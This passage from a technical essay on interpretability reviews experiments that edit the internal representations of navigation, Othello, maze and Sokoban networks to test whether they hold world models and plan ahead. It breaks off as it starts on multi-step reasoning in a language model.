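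They then added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the activations at layer 11 after every move, forced or not. Across 1,000 rides, detour success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The edit supplies only the taxi's position, not new streets or a route, so the extra successes must come from a map and a way of navigating that the network already had.

This counts against the idea that every failed detour reveals a missing or false street. But the repair prevented only 8.8 of the 36.9 points of failure, just under a quarter. The remaining failures may come from stray activity the edit did not remove, stopping in the wrong place or poor steering, and some could come from errors in the map. Beckmann and colleagues show convincingly that poor localisation contributes to the failures, but not that it explains all of them.

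Scores for other networks also suggest that detour success is a poor measure of map quality. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same benchmark on two smaller random-walk networks. One was also trained with NextLat, an objective that makes a network predict its own next internal state as well as the next move.

| Network | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Next intersection predicted correctly | Detour success |
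|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Nearly shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, with NextLat | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The two networks that nearly always fail the test also represent positions and streets badly, so the score detects a large deficit. It is much less useful for comparing the random-walk networks. The large network succeeds 14 points less often than the small one, although streets are easier to read from its activations. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the small network confuses intersections about a third as often as the large one. NextLat improved street prediction by 13 points but detour success by only one, which would be within sampling error for 1,000 rides.

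### How to push an agent without getting it lost

Forcing three moves out of four also makes planning difficult to see. If forcing is independent from move to move, the network gets to make k moves in a row with probability 0.25<sup>k</sup>. For a correction that takes four moves, that is 1 in 256. As the limit approaches, the rule allows only forced moves from which the taxi can still arrive, so the forced moves may help bring the taxi back and contribute to a successful ride.

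A single push followed by free movement would be more informative. The experimenter would choose a point early in the ride, move the taxi one or two intersections off its route, and check with a probe that the network still represents its position correctly. Each push should have a control ride in which the network reaches the same intersection by its own choice after the same number of moves. If the taxi does worse after the push than in the control ride, the length of the ride and the distance to the destination can't explain the difference.

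The push should also leave the taxi where the street that points towards the destination is the wrong one to take. Otherwise, the network could choose correctly using only its goal compass. If the network takes the misleading street while its position signal is strong, it has failed to plan from the new position. If the signal is weak and the network takes the better street only after the experimenter strengthens it, the network had not properly registered where the taxi was.

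## Why edit several features at once?

Most of the edits so far changed only one fact, and a policy can memorize a response to a single change. An agent trained on many versions of the two-corridor layout might learn "gap on the left, go right" without working out where either corridor leads. A *joint edit* prevents this by changing two or more features together, so that the correct response depends on their combination.

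### Two corridors and a crossover

In an invented puzzle, an agent stands at a fork below two corridors. The left corridor leads to the left end, the right corridor leads to the right end, and the goal is at one of the ends. The experimenter can add a crossover partway up that sends each corridor to the opposite end. The agent sees the whole layout before it moves. It can't turn back, so its first move decides where it ends up.

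In the usual layout, the goal is at the left end and there is no crossover. Two possible edits give four cases:

| Goal | Crossover | Correct first move | Head towards the goal | Go right if there is a crossover | Go right if anything has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | no | left | left | left | left |
| right | no | right | right | left | right |
| left | yes | right | left | right | right |
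| right | yes | left | right | right | right |

Moving the goal and adding the crossover each reverse the correct first move, so doing both restores it. The last rule in the table would pass an experiment that made the edits separately, and fails only when the experimenter makes them together.

No weighted sum of the two features with a threshold gets all four cases right. Let g be 1 if the goal is at the right end and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if there is a crossover and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy goes right when ag + bc > t and left otherwise. The four correct moves require:

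- 0 ≤ t (usual layout, left)
- a > t (goal moved, right)
- b > t (crossover added, right)
- a + b ≤ t (both, left)

The second and third lines give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last line.

If the agent is inconsistent, the experimenter has to compare how often it goes right in each case. Suppose it goes right 10% of the time in the usual layout and 90% of the time after either edit alone. Each edit then multiplies the odds of going right by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. After both edits, a policy that adds up the evidence from the two features would multiply the odds by 81 again, to 729:1, and go right 99.9% of the time. An equally inconsistent planner would go right 10% of the time.

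An agent that recomputes its successor representation under its old policy gets all four cases right, just as a planner does, because it has no choices to make after the fork. A second fork further up would distinguish it from a planner, as with the side passage in the two-corridor layout.

### Adding more crossovers

An agent could easily memorise four cases. With n possible crossovers at different heights, the correct first move is right if g plus the number of crossovers present is odd, and left if it is even. A full lookup table needs an entry for each of the 2<sup>n+1</sup> layouts, or 64 entries for five possible crossovers.

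A rule that ignores any one crossover scores exactly 50%. To see why, pair up the layouts that differ only in that crossover. The rule makes the same move in both, but the correct moves are opposite, so it is right once in every pair. A weighted sum with a threshold can do better, but its advantage shrinks as the number of crossovers grows:

| Crossovers | Layouts | Score of a rule that ignores one | Best score of a weighted sum |
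|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 64 | 50% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 2,048 | 50% | 62.3% |

With five crossovers, one of the best weighted sums counts the crossovers, adds one if the goal is on the right, and goes right if the total is at least three. It is correct for 42 of the 64 layouts.

The overall score doesn't show how close a failing agent came. An agent that follows the corridors past four crossovers but assumes the fifth is absent scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. The experimenter can tell the two apart by leaving out the top crossover and varying only the lower ones. This shows how far ahead the agent looks, much as cutting different links did in the two-corridor layout.

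There is a limit to what even a perfect score shows. A network trained on such puzzles may learn whether the total is odd or even (its *parity*) without following either corridor. Let s be the total, and let h<sub>k</sub> be 1 if s is at least k and 0 otherwise. Then

h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub> − h<sub>4</sub> + …

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. For s = 3 it is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and for s = 4 it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. A single layer can compute every h<sub>k</sub> at the same time, so extra crossovers need more units but not more steps. A pass therefore shows that the network combined the features, but not that it traced them one after another.

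With a third corridor, counting the crossovers would no longer be enough, because their order would matter. Suppose each crossover swaps two neighbouring corridors. An agent that starts in the first corridor ends in the third if it meets a swap of the first and second, then a swap of the second and third. If the swaps come in the opposite order, it ends in the second. The network could still find the answer without tracing the route. It could work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring crossovers at the same time, then combine those results in pairs until one remained, which would take three rounds for eight crossovers.

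### Which facts have to change together?

A crossover changes two links. Suppose the experimenter redirects the left-hand corridor to the right end but forgets to redirect the other one. Both corridors now lead to the right end. Either first move is correct if the goal is there, and neither is correct if the goal is at the left end, so the agent's choice doesn't show whether it planned.

Before making an edit, the experimenter has to list the facts that depend on the edited one. Adding a wall between two squares closes the link in both directions. Moving the goal empties its old square and changes its distance and bearing from the agent. When the experimenter edits the input, the network computes many of these consequences itself. An internal edit may come too late, because the network may have already computed the distance or bearing in an earlier layer. The same difficulty arises when an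 experimenter switches on several maze links inside a network, or edits one fact in a language model and leaves others that follow from it.

An edited world can be impossible in two ways. The rules may never produce it even though it still has a correct response, or it may contain a contradiction, such as a link that is open in one record and closed in another. If the network holds contradictory facts, the experimenter can't say which move is correct, so a strange move is not evidence that the agent fails to plan.

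### How one disc changes distant moves in Othello

Board edits have been studied most in transformers that play Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Suppose it is Black's turn, B3 to E3 hold white discs, F3 holds a black disc, and A3 and G3 are empty. Black can play at A3. If F3 were white, this row would no longer make A3 legal, even though F3 is five squares away.

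On a shorter line, joint edits produce a pattern much like the crossover's. Suppose A3 and D3 are empty, with two discs between them:

| B3 | C3 | Move that this row makes legal for Black |
|---|---|---|
| white | black | A3 |
| black | black | none |
| white | white | none |
| black | white | D3 |

Changing either disc removes the legal move. Changing both creates one at the other end.

The early experiments changed one disc at a time. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of squares alone, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour.

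The error count for an edit compares the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, adding the illegal moves included to the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that it can't. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so a board with any mistake has at least two errors. After the edits, the network therefore made mistakes on at most 6% of the reachable boards and 3% of the unreachable ones.

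Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler edit. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. They could therefore change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc in the same way cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

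These results are strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They are not evidence of planning, because the legal next moves follow from the current board without lookahead.

The edits also left some contradictory facts in place. A transformer keeps separate activations for each move in the game so far, and Li and colleagues edited only those for the latest move. Later layers could still get information about the original game from the activations for earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that this remaining information limits how often such edits succeed.

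Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this "flipped" direction for one disc, instead of adding a direction for its owner, reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. An experimenter who changes a disc back to its old colour may therefore leave behind a record that it was just flipped.

### Does it matter if the edited board is impossible?

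Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) tested this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* by training the same kind of network on four versions of Othello. In one simplified version, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and discs never change colour. The number of moves then fixes the number of discs of each colour, so changing one disc's colour always gives an impossible board. Changing the colours of one black and one white disc keeps the totals the same, and some of the resulting boards are possible.

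Their most successful editing method used a second network, which they trained to produce the first network's activations from a description of the board. They gave it a description of the edited board and overwrote the first network's activations at one layer with its output. This replaces the representation of the whole board at once instead of adjusting that of a single disc.

They scored each edit in two ways. The first score covers only the squares whose legality should change, and runs from −1 (the prediction matches the original board) to +1 (it matches the edited board). The second covers the whole prediction, with 1 meaning perfect and 0 meaning no better than making no edit.

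| Version of Othello | Discs changed | Edited board | Squares that should change | Whole prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | possible | +0.83 | 0.62 |
| Standard | 1 | impossible | +0.79 | 0.62 |
| Simplified | 2 | possible | +0.88 | 0.78 |
| Simplified | 2 | impossible | +0.65 | 0.08 |
| Simplified | 1 | impossible | −0.03 | 0.26 |

In standard Othello, whether the edited board is possible hardly matters, which agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. In the simplified version, two-disc edits that produced impossible boards moved the predictions for the targeted squares most of the way to their intended values but disrupted much of the rest of the prediction. These edits would have looked successful to an experimenter who checked only the squares that should change.

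Impossible boards do not explain every failure. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the second network on just one point in the game, changing a single disc in the simplified version scored +0.86, even though no game could lead to the resulting boards. The failure in the last row of the table therefore came at least partly from the editing method.

In another version, players follow the standard placement rule but discs never change colour, so each square holds the same colour in every game that fills it. None of the editing methods worked on this version. A network trained on it never needs to represent a disc's colour separately from its square, so there may be no separate fact to edit.

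The crossover puzzle could go wrong in the same way. If every training maze with a crossover also had its goal on the right, the network might represent the two as one feature. So the features should vary independently in training, while the experimenter holds back many of their full combinations for the test. With five crossovers, for example, the training mazes could include all four combinations of every pair of features and still leave out half of the 64 layouts.

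### One general rule or many local ones?

A network could find legal Othello moves by following each line outwards from an empty square until it reaches one of the player's own discs. Alternatively, it could store a separate rule for every line that makes a particular move legal. It would need only 960 rules, an average of 16 for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. A network that checked all 960 at once would respond correctly to any edit of the board, including joint edits, without following a line disc by disc.

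To find rules of this kind, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained small decision trees to predict the activation of each of the network's units from the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. They also describe a unit that earlier researchers found in one of the first layers. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit pushes the network to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

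To test whether the units matter, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, each of which makes a move there legal, and switched off the units that respond to one of them. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34.4% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 7.9% of positions with the other pattern. The units therefore contribute to the specific patterns that the trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

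This supports the view that local rules account for much of the network's behavior, but doesn't show that they account for all of it. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that track changes of ownership over several moves and don't fit their trees. The network may also use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using it.

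The network seems to represent the board separately from the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. An edit made with one game's probes worked nearly as well in the other game, even when the two had different rules for legal moves. In a network trained on two similar games, a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 determined which game's rules applied. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, those legal in standard Othello initially received 48% of the probability. Pushing the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing it in the other lowered it to 1%. An experimenter could therefore edit a disc and the rules together, using a pair of games in which the same disc makes different moves legal.

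Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited several discs on the board at once by adding up their directions. They found almost no errors in the network's predictions on the resulting boards. They also checked that no group of discs was cut off from the rest, which rules out some impossible boards but not all.

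The experiment is a weaker test of combination than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths per disc on each test board, or 1,000 combinations for three discs. The result is therefore better evidence that a suitable joint edit exists than that an experimenter could choose one in advance. Second, they seem to have picked the discs at random, and only 36% of pairs of squares share a row, column or diagonal. When two discs lie on different lines, the effects of changing them often just add together. Pairs like B3 and C3 in the earlier example would be a stricter test.

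Most of these experiments also use only edits that immediately change the legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) adapted Othello networks to new tasks using little data, and found that the networks generalised more according to which next moves were legal than according to the full board. This is a reason to test edits with delayed effects too, because a network could treat two boards as much the same if they allow the same next moves, even if they allow different moves later.

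An Othello edit that requires two steps would change a disc in a way that leaves the next legal moves the same but changes which moves are legal after one particular reply. The experimenter would then give the network that reply. To respond correctly, the network would have to combine the edited disc with the discs that the reply turns over. The edit would also have to persist through the extra move, which an edit to the latest position alone may not do. Brodjian and colleagues made edits last by also rewriting the history.

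## What happened when maze solvers and Sokoban agents were edited from inside?

An Othello network can respond to most board edits just by working out which moves are now legal. Mazes and Sokoban puzzles are a harder test, because the best next move may depend on a wall or a link many moves away. In maze transformers, researchers have edited facts about the world (single links), but in Sokoban agents they have mostly edited the agent's representation of its own future moves.

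### Single links in a maze transformer

Spies and colleagues trained their transformers on mazes without loops. All the squares were connected in the 5-by-5 mazes, while the 6-by-6 mazes were sparser. The researchers then studied two networks more closely, which they nicknamed Stan and Terry. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan learned a separate code for each position in the text, while Terry uses rotary codes, which represent how far apart two symbols are. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

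In both networks, the first layer combines information about the two squares of a link at the semicolon that follows them. Terry represents each link with a single autoencoder feature. Stan uses two, one for the particular link and one that is much the same for every link. This may explain why earlier researchers could not edit networks like Stan with linear probes, since an edit along a probe's direction would have changed both features at once.

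The researchers tested the edits on 200 examples for each link. They counted only mazes that the network had solved before the edit. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved as the changed maze required. Adding links worked better than removing them.

For Stan, adding a link worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. The failed removals are not evidence about how Stan uses links, because Stan failed on the mazes used to test them even when its activations were not edited. To test a removal, the researchers added an extra link to the maze text and then tried to switch it off inside the network. Each link takes up four symbols, so the extra link made the text longer than any Stan had seen in training, and Stan had learned position codes only for shorter texts.

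The 35% is more impressive than it looks for the same reason. Stan fails when the text spells out an extra link, but it can sometimes use the link when the edit adds it without lengthening the text. So Stan can sometimes find a path through a maze with more links than it was trained on, even though it can't read such a maze from text.

Terry can read longer texts, so the same explanation doesn't apply to its removals. Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformers rely more on signs that a link is present than on signs that it is absent. Leftover information could also be responsible, because switching off a feature at the semicolons leaves the names of the two squares side by side in the text, where later layers can read them again. Adding a link doesn't contradict the text in this way, because the text never states that a link is missing.

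### How much did the new link leave to work out?

A loop-free maze that joins 25 squares has exactly 24 links, and any further link creates a loop. The transformers had never seen a loop in training, so they had never had to choose between two routes to the same target. (In a sparser maze, the new link may only attach a square that was cut off before.)

This makes a correct response more informative. One way to solve any loop-free maze is to remove dead ends repeatedly until only the path from the start to the target remains. If an edit creates a loop along that path, this method leaves both sides of the loop and cannot choose between them. A network that reliably takes the shorter side must therefore be doing more than removing dead ends.

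How far it has to look ahead depends on where the new link is. Suppose that the path from the start to the target takes 12 moves, and number its squares from 0 to 12. Here are two possible edits:

- The new link joins square 2 directly to square 9. The new path takes 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 moves. When the network reaches square 2, the opening is right beside it, so the edit depth there is one.
- A side passage leaves square 2 and comes to a dead end after four moves. The new link joins that dead end to square 9. The new path takes 2 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 10 moves, and the network has to enter a former dead end because of a link five moves ahead. The edit depth at square 2 is five.

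A rule that favours new openings pointing towards the target could produce the correct response to the first edit without any lookahead. The same rule would not lead the agent off the old path after the second edit.

Spies and colleagues pool their results across links at different distances from the start. Their experiment is good evidence that the transformers use the links they represent, but it doesn't show how far ahead they can use them, because the successes may come mainly from links right beside the square where the old and new paths split.

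Distance from the start would be only a rough guide. A new link beginning at square 8 would be far from the start, but the network would be right next to it when it had to choose. It would be better to sort the examples by edit depth at the square where the paths diverge, and to score the network's choice there. The existing 200 examples per link might be enough for this, with no new training.

### A Sokoban agent with a readable plan

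Lookahead matters more in Sokoban because one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent pushes a box by stepping onto its square but cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Each standard level has four boxes and four targets.

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has three layers. Each is an 8-by-8 grid whose squares correspond to those of the board, with 32 numbers per square. Before every move, the network updates all three layers three times. Each round of updates is called a *tick*.

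In a single update, a square's numbers depend mainly on the 3-by-3 patch around it, so detailed information about a distant wall takes several updates to reach that square. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

The probes described earlier decode the agent's future steps and box pushes from this memory, and each sees only the 32 numbers for one square. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post that summarises the research, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's moves and above 0.86 for the boxes in every layer. Probes that read the board instead of the network's memory scored 0.2 and 0.25. (The score is a macro F1, where 1 is perfect. It gives all five labels equal weight, so a probe can't score well just by answering "never" everywhere.)

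Together, the readings for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. They contain mistakes, especially about how the agent will walk between pushes, but the network mostly corrects these later.

### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues used levels with a short route and a long one to test whether these representations guide the agent. In one set, the agent had to walk to the boxes. In the other, three boxes were next to their targets, and the agent could push the fourth along either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each kind and made eight rotated or reflected versions of each, for a total of 200 levels per set.

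The edit marked the squares of the short route as "never" and added the direction of the first step or push on the long route. It counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
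| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random ones in every layer, which is strong evidence that these representations influence the agent's behaviour. However, the random edits affected the agent more than a control should. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across the five random probes, so some random directions must have diverted the agent often. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the final layer, where random edits almost never worked.

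These are plan edits, so even a high success rate is weak evidence that the agent can work out a route for itself. The experimenters had already decided that it should change routes, so the agent did not have to discover this.

Bush and colleagues also tried the edit without marking the short route. Success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's routes largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and plans the boxes' routes more by extending the pushes it already represents.

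Plan edits worked less well on ordinary difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tried to change single moves on levels that an agent can't solve greedily. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, and edits to the agent's direction only 7.1%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, which are for whole levels with two prepared routes.

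Many of the box edits seem to have failed because the new push would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, the score rose to 82.5% for box edits and 20.7% for edits to the agent's direction. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

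This resistance is some evidence that the network evaluates its plans, because a network that carried out any stored plan would push a box into a corner as readily as anywhere else. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, and they point out that the other squares still held contradictory information, which may have caused some of the failures.

### A plan edit with a consequence to work out

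Bush and colleagues ran another experiment in which the agent had to work out more for itself. Each level has a corridor with one box and one target at the far end. Another target lies in the corridor's entrance, with a box right beside it. The agent has to push that box out of the way. Pushing it onto the target looks attractive but seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without extra time, the agent solved none of the 200 levels.

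One edit inserted the correct direction for the box, which supplies the answer. The other inserted only the information that the agent would step onto the target in the entrance and into the corridor. To use this, the network has to infer that a box in the entrance would block the agent and that it must therefore push the box somewhere else.

Both edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail, but they did so in different layers. In the second layer, writing in the agent's step was highly successful, while writing in the box's direction did no better than a random edit. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues take this to suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its planned moves in the second layer, or between the second and third.

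Of the plan edits in these two studies, this one needs the most inference, because it concerns where the agent will walk, while the test measures what happens to a box. The inference is still short, because the experimenters themselves traced the route from the far end of the corridor to discover that the agent needs the entrance.

### When walls appear and vanish

Bush and colleagues also edited the world itself during play. They added walls across the boxes' routes and removed walls to open shorter ones. After each change, they decoded the agent's plan over the next few moves.

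In all five examples with a new wall, the network replaced the blocked route with one that worked. Some of the replacements are hard to explain with a goal-direction rule. In one level, the agent had planned to push the box straight down to the target. After the wall appeared, the new plan took the box right, down, left and then up, so the box went past the target and came back to it.

When a wall was removed, the plan changed to the shorter route in three examples and stayed the same in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. That would explain the difference between adding and removing a wall, because an added wall makes the old plan impossible, while a removed wall leaves it usable but longer than necessary.

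The maze transformers showed the opposite pattern, responding better to added links than to removed ones. But those edits were internal, so the original maze text could still conflict with them. The Sokoban agent saw the new board, so its observation contained no old wall or opening.

These are ten selected examples in handmade levels, with no success rates. They show that the network can replan around a new wall, but not how often it does so or how the distance to the wall affects its replanning.

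### What extra thinking time changes

Making the agent wait gives a better measure of distance. Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to five thinking steps at the start of a level while its network kept running, with each step adding three ticks. Over five steps, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

They then used levels like those with the blocked corridor, but varied the corridor's length. The tempting push was the same in every version, while the reason to avoid it lay further and further away. With 80 levels of each length, the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them was:

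| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

(The paper's text once gives the second length as 4, but the levels it tested had corridors of 6.)

This resembles the series of cuts in the two-corridor layout, because the correct first action stays the same while the fact that determines it moves further away. The agent needed about one more thinking step for four more squares. An agent that recognised the whole pattern at once should not need extra time for a longer corridor.

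However, this network cannot take in the details of the whole board at once. Its updates pass information between neighbouring squares, so even a crude warning would take longer to arrive from the end of a long corridor. In the plans decoded from examples with the longest corridors, the agent's path grew backwards from the far box, and the first push changed once the path reached the entrance. That looks much more like working out a route than responding to a general warning.

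Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six thinking steps raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%. In levels it solved only with the extra time, it had been placing its first box about four moves too early.

Their agent also gave itself time to think by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level, even though every move reduced its reward. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long pause, at least the next 30 moves were the same in at least 60% of levels.

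After editing a wall, it is therefore better to score the first push that differs between the two routes than the agent's next step, because the agent may start by walking in a circle.

### How the network builds and abandons a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the network from the 2024 study. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In many of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a particular direction. They call these *path channels*, a term that also covers channels that combine several directions.

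Wiping the values that the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
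2. *Plan extension kernels*, which are small sets of weights linking neighbouring squares, lengthen the pieces forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them.
4. If several directions compete at one square, the strongest suppresses the others.

The negative values also let the network abandon a path it has already built. The kernels that carry positive values along a path also carry negative values, so a dead end gradually weakens the path leading to it.

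A toy version shows the effect. Suppose that a path runs through four squares to a wall. The squares start with a value of 1, and the wall is fixed at −1. At each update, every square takes the average of its own value and that of the next square towards the wall:

p′(i) = ½(p(i) + p(i+1))

| Updates | 4 squares from wall | 3 squares | 2 squares | 1 square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
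| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.88 | −0.98 |

The square next to the wall drops to 0 after one update, and the others follow after three, five and seven. If a fork lies four squares from the wall and the other branch has a small positive value, that branch takes over at the seventh update. The real network has different weights and many interacting channels, but the number of updates it needs should also depend on distance.

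In a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a path grow backwards from the target, pass a fork and run into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path, and the other branch at the fork then grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network instead tried to join the two pieces through the wall.

They repeated this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a path had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for channels that represent nearer moves. The lower rate may be because negative values in those channels also help to choose between competing directions. These results are good evidence that the negative values cause much of the backtracking.

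In the same study, the network didn't seem to compare the lengths of its routes. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When the researchers started the network with both routes complete except for their last two squares, it took the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. The network normally takes shorter routes because it finishes connecting them sooner.

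This could explain why the agent that Bush and colleagues studied sometimes ignored the removal of a wall. Its old route was already complete and could suppress the new route before it could develop. If so, the failure would come from a weakness in how the network compares routes, and the network may still have registered the opening correctly. The two agents are different networks, although Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and similar kernels in four more DRCs they trained separately.

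The results also bear on whether the agent counts as a planner. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation in the network of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that it did not generate several plans and choose the best. The later study found that the network represents competing paths and has a way of choosing between them. It can reject a path because the path is blocked, which is a form of evaluation, but it favors short paths only indirectly.

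### What should an obstacle written into the network do?

If this account is right, it predicts what should happen when an experimenter adds an obstacle inside the network and leaves the board alone.

One way to do it would be to change the signal that carries the board into the network. In the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, this signal is e = Ex + b, where x is the picture of the board and E and b are fixed. Suppose δ is the change in the picture that would draw a new wall. Then

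E(x + δ) + b = e + Eδ

The three layers receive the board only through e, so adding Eδ at every step has exactly the same effect as drawing the wall. This would count as an internal edit, but it could not reveal anything that an input edit could not also reveal.

A more informative edit would leave e unchanged and write the negative values that walls normally produce into the path channels at one square of the shorter route. The experimenter would have to edit the channels for every direction, for both the boxes and the agent, and repeat the edit at every tick because the picture still shows open floor at that square. The backtracking experiment did the reverse, making the values at real walls positive.

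The account makes several predictions for a level with a short and a long route:

- The short route should weaken first beside the edited square, and then further and further back towards the fork.
- The long route should take over at the fork, although the experimenter has written nothing on it.
- The switch should take longer when the obstacle is further from the fork. If the signal travels as it did in the corridor levels, an obstacle 6 squares away might need about one thinking step and one 14 squares away about three.
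- The same edit on a square that neither route uses should leave the choice unchanged.

This edit supplies only one local fact, unlike Bush and colleagues' plan edits. The network has to work backward from that fact to the fork and find the other route.

The edit is still ambiguous, because a negative value in a path channel could represent a wall or just a decision not to push a box that way. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could place the obstacle where the *agent* has to stand. To push a box to the right, the agent must be on the square to the left of the box. An obstacle on that square prevents the push even though the box's route is clear. The correct response is to send the box another way, and the experimenter would not have edited any square on either route.

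The kernels that extend a box's route from square to square do not check where the agent must stand, so the network would need another mechanism to pass this test. It may well have one. In several examples from Bush and colleagues, the decoded plan first sent a box along a short corridor, then switched to a longer route because the agent could not get behind the box.

If an agent failed to respond to a distant obstacle, that failure would need a separate check, because signals fade along a path. In a 40-by-40 level, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the plan extend further, and the agent then solved the level. If the same change made the agent respond to a distant obstacle, the original failure would have come from a weak signal, not from an inability to use it.

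Even when the agent switches to the correct route, the experimenter needs a comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues note that slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason. The experimenter would therefore need to test many levels and show that obstacles on the short route change the agent's choice much more often than obstacles that don't affect the best route.

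## Do language models carry an edit through several steps?

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the association from Dallas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step, Texas, inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and then edited that step.

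### Swapping Texas for California

The researchers trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features that resemble those of a sparse autoencoder. The replacement let them draw a graph of how the features influence one another on a given prompt. Because it only approximates the model, they treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the real one:

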